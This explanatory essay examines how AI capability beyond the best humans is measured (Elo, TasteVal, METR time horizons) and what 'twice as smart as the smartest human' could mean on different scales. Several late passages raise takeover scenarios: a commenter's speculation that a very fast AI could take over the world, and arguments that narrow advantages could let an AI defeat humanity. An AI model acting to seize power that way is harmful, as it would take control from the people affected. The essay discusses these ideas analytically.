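Elo ratings and TasteVal can measure AI beyond the level of the best human because they compare machines with machines. How quickly a model reaches the experts' best result doesn't show how far past it the model could go. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the result to the experts' scale. Opus 5.0 was roughly 1.29 times as efficient as the experts, and Opus 5.5 was roughly 1.8 times as efficient as Opus 5.0, so Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. They decided against time horizons partly because those would have needed experts at every level of the scale. Their method adds error because the conversion between neighbouring reference points varied up to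 ninefold from task to task.

The highest Elo rating a player can reach depends on the game. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, so a superintelligence could rate no higher than a child who plays perfectly.

All four measures are weakest at carrying over to other kinds of work. A chess rating doesn't show whether a program can write a letter. Time horizons cover more, but METR (2026) found that they vary widely between fields. They were about the same for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, partly because the models processed images poorly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

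Models also do worse on tasks that need judgment and can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The gap shows up inside AI companies too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI's and Google's own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR would expect some of this gap, since it warns that its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic marking, which most jobs lack.

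The Remote Labor Index covers the widest range of work, but a model that scores well on it may still not be a good employee. Fable 5.2 matched professionals on 41.3% of the index's freelance projects in the same month that Hong found the model didn't meet the standard Epoch sets for its own staff.

TasteVal tested part of the problem by withholding the scores on four of the tasks, since in real research nobody supplies a reliable score after every experiment. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the comparison is harsh on the model because the experts could see their scores.

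The predicted arrival date of superintelligence depends a lot on whether TasteVal's results carry over to the rest of AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn put TasteVal's growth rate into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts that date, and assumed that the skills they hadn't measured, such as choosing a problem worth solving, would improve just as fast. The median date moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast.

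## What "2x as smart as the smartest human" can mean

"Twice as smart as the smartest human" is a common informal threshold for superintelligence. It could mean twice the IQ, twice the speed, twice the output, twice the odds of success, or a lead over the best human that is twice as large as some lead we already know. Doubling an IQ score is meaningless because the IQ scale has no true zero. The other meanings are usable, but they describe very different machines.

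### Twice the speed

Comparing speeds means timing the person and the machine on the same task, done to the same quality. An AI twice as fast as the best living physicist would do ten years of that physicist's work in five. It wouldn't solve any problem the physicist couldn't solve with more time.

Doubling speed is a very small gain for a computer. Bostrom writes that an artificial neuron can work a million times faster than a biological one, and AI agents already finish many tasks several times faster than people. But some writers don't count speed as intelligence. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosophical analysis of the idea that intelligent machines will design still more intelligent ones, assumes that a machine doesn't get smarter just by getting faster.

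Enough speed might make up for anything else, but it would take far more than a doubling. One reader of *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, Yudkowsky's story about a club chess player who can't accept how much better other players are, argued that someone with an IQ in the nineties could match any intellectual achievement, given pen, paper and perhaps billions of years. Another reader replied that an immortal dog could do the same if trained to carry out a language model's calculations, but that the model, not the dog, would then understand the subject.

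Thinking faster also doesn't shorten the time spent waiting. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 of thinking and 60 of waiting for experiments. Someone who thinks twice as fast finishes in 80 days, and someone who thinks infinitely fast still needs 60. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland says that, as he recalls, his group's model predicts that unlimited programming labour would speed up AI research only about 15 times, because researchers would still have a limited number of chips to run experiments on.

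### Twice the output

Programmers call someone who gets ten times as much done as an ordinary developer a "10x developer", without meaning that the person is ten times as intelligent. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* explains how a smaller difference in skill can have such a large effect. If a weak programmer's plan has twice as many steps as it needs, and each step takes twice as long as it should, the project takes four times as long. By the same reasoning, an AI twice as good as the best human at both planning and carrying out plans would have four times the output.

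The essay illustrates this with a well-known puzzle. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other, each at 10 miles per hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles per hour until they meet. A solver can find the total distance the fly covers by adding up an infinite series of ever shorter trips, or by noticing that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles. A solver who spots the shortcut may finish many times faster than one who doesn't, even if the two are about equally clever.

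The essay leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research. The multiple would be closer to three if progress comes mostly from long runs of routine work, and closer to a thousand if human researchers keep missing breakthroughs they could have found in their existing data.

A scientist twice as able as the best one today might also make only a few more discoveries. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, another set of reading notes on Bostrom's book, estimated that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Someone who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, attributed the decline to easy discoveries running out. Many laboratories could do the first graphene experiments, but each one after that was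 harder.

Output is hard to measure even when it is clearly defined. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, tracks how much AI speeds up programming at the leading AI companies. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a METR study that found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low, and a survey of Anthropic's staff in which the average answer was 4 times. One of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, settled on an estimate of 2 times.

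### A lead twice as large as a known one

The group also has a definition of superintelligence that resembles the popular phrase. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), an AI counts as superintelligent if, in virtually every kind of mental work, its lead over the best humans is "2x greater" than their own lead over the median professional. As a formula:

AI − best human = 2 × (best human − median professional)

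The model has a similar milestone for AI research alone, which compares an AI with the top and median researchers at a leading AI company.

This definition compares two differences, so it only requires an interval scale. Moving the zero doesn't change either difference, and changing the unit multiplies both by the same number. Suppose the smartest human has an IQ of 195 and we use the average person, at 100, in place of the median professional. The gap is 95 points, so the AI needs an IQ of 195 + 190 = 385. In T-scores, the average person has 50 and the smartest human 113.3. The gap is 63.3, so the AI needs 113.3 + 126.7 = 240, which converts back to an IQ of 385. Doubling the gap gives the same answer on both scales, unlike doubling the scores themselves.

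Chess ratings show how large such a lead would be. The best player is rated about 2,850, and a typical professional can be represented by 2,500, the rating required to become a grandmaster. With this 350-point lead, Elo's formula predicts that the best player would score 88% against the professional. An AI with twice that lead over the best player would be rated 3,550, and the best player would be expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(700/400)), or about 2%, against it.

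The words "2x greater than" are ambiguous, though. Some people would call a gap of 1,050 points "2x greater" than one of 350, because it is greater by twice 350, but the formula gives 700. Someone who hears the definition second-hand might also think that the AI only has to be twice as far above the professional as the best human is.

| Meaning | AI's rating | Best human's expected score |
|---|---|---|
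| Twice the odds of beating the best human that an equal player has | 2,970 | 33% |
| Twice as far above the typical professional as the best human is | 3,200 | 12% |
| A lead over the best human of twice 350 points | 3,550 | 2% |
| A lead over the best human of three times 350 points | 3,900 | 0.2% |

An AI with twice the odds would be only 88 points above Carlsen's record. The strongest chess programs are rated around 3,600 on computer lists, so they already have roughly the doubled lead, if those ratings are comparable with human ones.

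The answer also depends on who counts as typical. If a typical professional is rated 2,600, the AI needs a rating of 3,350. If we use a club player rated 1,500 instead, it needs 5,550, far above any existing program. To address this problem, the AI Futures Project defines its "median professional" as a hypothetical person, the median of everyone who has taken the SAT if all of them had trained professionally for the task. The threshold therefore doesn't depend on how many people work in a field or how good they are.

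### The same lead in hours and in ratios

Suppose the median professional takes four hours to do a task and the best human takes one, a lead of three hours. An AI with twice that lead over the best human would have to finish six hours sooner than the best human, which is impossible because the best human takes only one hour.

Using ratios gives a sensible answer. The best human is four times as fast as the median professional. If the AI's lead over the best human is twice that lead, the factor of four applies twice, so the AI is 4 × 4 = 16 times as fast as the best human and takes 3.75 minutes.

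Counting tasks per hour gives a third answer from the same two people's times. The median professional does a quarter of a task per hour and the best human does one, a gap of 0.75. To beat the best human by twice that gap, the AI needs to do 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 tasks per hour, or one every 24 minutes.

Chess has the same problem, although it is less obvious in Elo ratings. The Elo scale works in ratios, since every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. We could instead give each player a "strength" and let the odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths, which would predict the result of every game equally well. If the professional's strength is 1, the champion's is 7.5, and the AI's must be 7.5 + 2 × 6.5 = 20.5. An AI with that strength has an Elo rating of only 3,025, and the champion should score 27% against it instead of 2%.

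This matters for forecasts because the AI Futures Project puts a lot of weight on "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Lifland explains on AXRP that someone with five times better taste gets five times as much value out of the same computing time. The group's latest estimates are that the top researcher at a leading company has about four times the taste of the median one. An AI with a doubled lead therefore has either 2.5 times the top researcher's taste or 16 times.

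Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert in TasteVal, which measures something close to research taste. If those experts were as good as the top researcher at a leading company, which they may not have been, Opus 5.5 would be nearly superintelligent on one scale and far from it on the other. At TasteVal's rate of one doubling every three months, AI would reach the first scale's threshold of 2.5 in less than two weeks and the second's threshold of 16 in about eight months.

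### How the AI Futures Project chooses a scale

The AI Futures Project avoids this choice by measuring gaps in standard deviations. We imagine drawing an unlimited number of researchers from whatever process produced the real ones, as if we could recruit from parallel Earths. We then work out what share of them the AI would beat and convert that share into standard deviations using the bell curve, as IQ testers do with percentiles. Since the method starts from ranks, it gives the same answer whether we measure hours per task or tasks per hour.

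However, the method depends on how rare extreme ability is. If research taste follows a bell curve, an AI with the doubled lead has 2.5 times the top researcher's taste. If the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve, it has 16 times as much. Data on real researchers might show which curve fits better in the ordinary range, but the definition applies the curve far outside that range. The best of 1,000 researchers is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so the AI has to be 9.3 above it, a level that about one researcher in 10^20 would reach. An AI measured against the smartest of 8 billion people has to be 19 standard deviations above the median, a level that one person in 10^80 would reach.

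The definition is still more useful than the popular phrase. It applies to one kind of work at a time, so nobody has to weight different abilities to get an overall score. It also requires that the AI be able to do 95% of US remote jobs at the required level, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The group acknowledges that its step from skill at AI research to skill at everything else is very rough. In conversation, Lifland describes the superintelligence milestone as AI that is "much better than the best human". A forecasting model needs a threshold, and the factor of two mostly serves to define "much".

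### Definitions without a multiplier

Most definitions of superintelligence don't include a number. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) wrote only that it would be much smarter than the best human brains. In his 2014 book, he distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at jobs they can divide up. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

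*Superintelligence 5* compares these with the ways a baker could be better, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. Someone who works ten times as fast should find a fact online in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching separately will find it only a little sooner than one. *Superintelligence 5* says it is "not obvious" how to multiply quality by a particular factor. This is a problem for the phrase "twice as smart", because quality is what most people mean by "smart". Bostrom also suggests that advantages in quality may matter more than advantages in speed or memory.

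Bostrom thinks that any of the three forms could eventually do what the others do, even if each starts out best at different work. His reason is that a fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one, and a large group could do the same.

Chalmers also uses a lead, defining superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. How this compares with being twice as smart as the smartest human depends on whether we measure the lead as a difference or a ratio. Suppose a mouse can solve one kind of problem and the smartest human can solve 1,000. As a difference, the human's lead is 999, so the AI needs to solve at least 1,999 kinds, almost exactly twice as many as the human. As a ratio, the human's lead is 1,000 to one, so the AI needs to solve at least a million.

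Chalmers noticed that if an argument that machines will become superintelligent works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, such as a logarithmic one. He suggests requiring a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100, on a scale where that multiple would reasonably count as superintelligence. But then we choose the scale to fit our intuition about what counts as superintelligence, so the number adds little.

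He also points out that machines could keep improving forever, but by only a limited amount in total. If each generation's percentage gain is half the previous one's, starting with 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, so no machine would ever be twice as smart as the first.

Google DeepMind's 2026 report compares AI with organisations. Genewein and colleagues use "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that needs at most about a tenth of the time. With 30,000 experts, that is 300,000 years of expert work in about a year or less. The experts have only 2010 technology, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and let it solve the problem.

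This sets a far higher bar than any single person does, and using it doesn't require putting intelligence on a scale. Nobody can run the experiment, but one could look for problems that a whole field had already worked on for a decade. Genewein and colleagues considered a different test, based on whether a large group of people could still add anything to the AI's work. They rejected it partly because it might set the bar much higher still if people can use AI to increase their own abilities.

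### What a listener learns from the phrase

People who hear "twice as smart as the smartest human" will probably imagine an AI that is clearly smarter than every person but not godlike. The phrase is useful because people often picture either a machine that matches a clever professional or one that can do anything, and a great deal could happen in between. Second Thoughts calls this middle stage "intermediate superintelligence" and argues that it deserves more attention, because people will have to learn to manage AI that is smarter than they are while they can still understand it.

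In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish "superhuman" from "superintelligent" AI. They call an AI "superhuman" if it is better overall than the smartest individuals, even slightly, and "superintelligent" if it is so far ahead that no person or group can compete with it in any practically important domain. They add that an AI wouldn't have to be superintelligent to cause human extinction. An AI that is "only" twice as smart as the smartest human may therefore be no safer than a vastly smarter one.

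"2x as smart" also doesn't specify speed. In one of Chalmers's examples, each new machine is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. The eighth generation is a little over twice as intelligent as the starting point, but 256 times as fast. A commenter on *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* feared that an AI with an IQ of around 140 could take over the world if it acted 100,000 times as fast as a person. That is speculation, but it illustrates how an AI may be dangerous without being smarter than the smartest human.

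The phrase also doesn't specify how many copies of the AI are running. A company can run many copies of a model at once, though people who hear the phrase tend to imagine one genius. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for ten years, a company that can run one copy of today's best model could run ten billion. Copies can also share what they learn, and they don't get tired or ill. Second Thoughts guesses that advantages like these could make AI several times as productive as people of the same intelligence, which is more than some meanings of "twice as smart" would add.

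A listener can't work out the AI's goals from its intelligence either. Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. He and his coauthors could extrapolate trends to predict the AI's abilities, but they worked out its goals at a whiteboard. He calls this kind of prediction one of the hardest parts of the project.

An AI's power would depend on its circumstances as well as its mind. Genewein and colleagues stress that even a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", since physics and mathematics limit what any machine can do. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, argues that a strong advantage in only one or two areas might be enough for an AI to defeat humanity, because small leads in technology or planning have often let one human group defeat another. Both claims can be true, since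 an AI could be far from all-powerful and still win, especially if people had already given it money, computers and laboratories.

### Clearer wordings

A good replacement for the phrase should pass two tests. A change of units shouldn't alter its meaning, and there should be some result that would show it to be false. "Twice as smart as the smartest human" fails both. These do better:

| What the speaker means | Clearer wording |
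|---|---|
| Faster | "It does the best expert's work in half the time, to the same standard." |
| More efficient | "It needs half as much computing time as the best researcher to get the same result." |
| More likely to win | "It takes 98 points out of 100 from the world champion." |
| Better than any person | "It beats the best human at almost every kind of intellectual work." |
| Better than any organisation | "In one year, it solves problems that 10,000 experts couldn't solve in ten." |

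The claim "Its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over a typical professional" fails the test of units, despite sounding just as precise, because the lead can be measured in different ways. If the best human is four times as fast as a typical professional and finishes a task in an hour, the AI would take 24 minutes if the lead is a difference in speed, or 3.75 minutes if it is multiplicative. The claim passes if the speaker adds the scale: "The best human is four times as fast as a typical professional, and the AI is 16 times as fast as the best human."

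For a general audience, "much better than the best human experts at almost every kind of intellectual work, but not all-powerful" gives the same impression as the original phrase. "Much" is vague, but obviously so, and nobody will mistake it for a measurement. If the point is how dangerous the AI would be, the speaker should also mention how fast it runs, how many copies there are, what it is trying to do, and what it can control.
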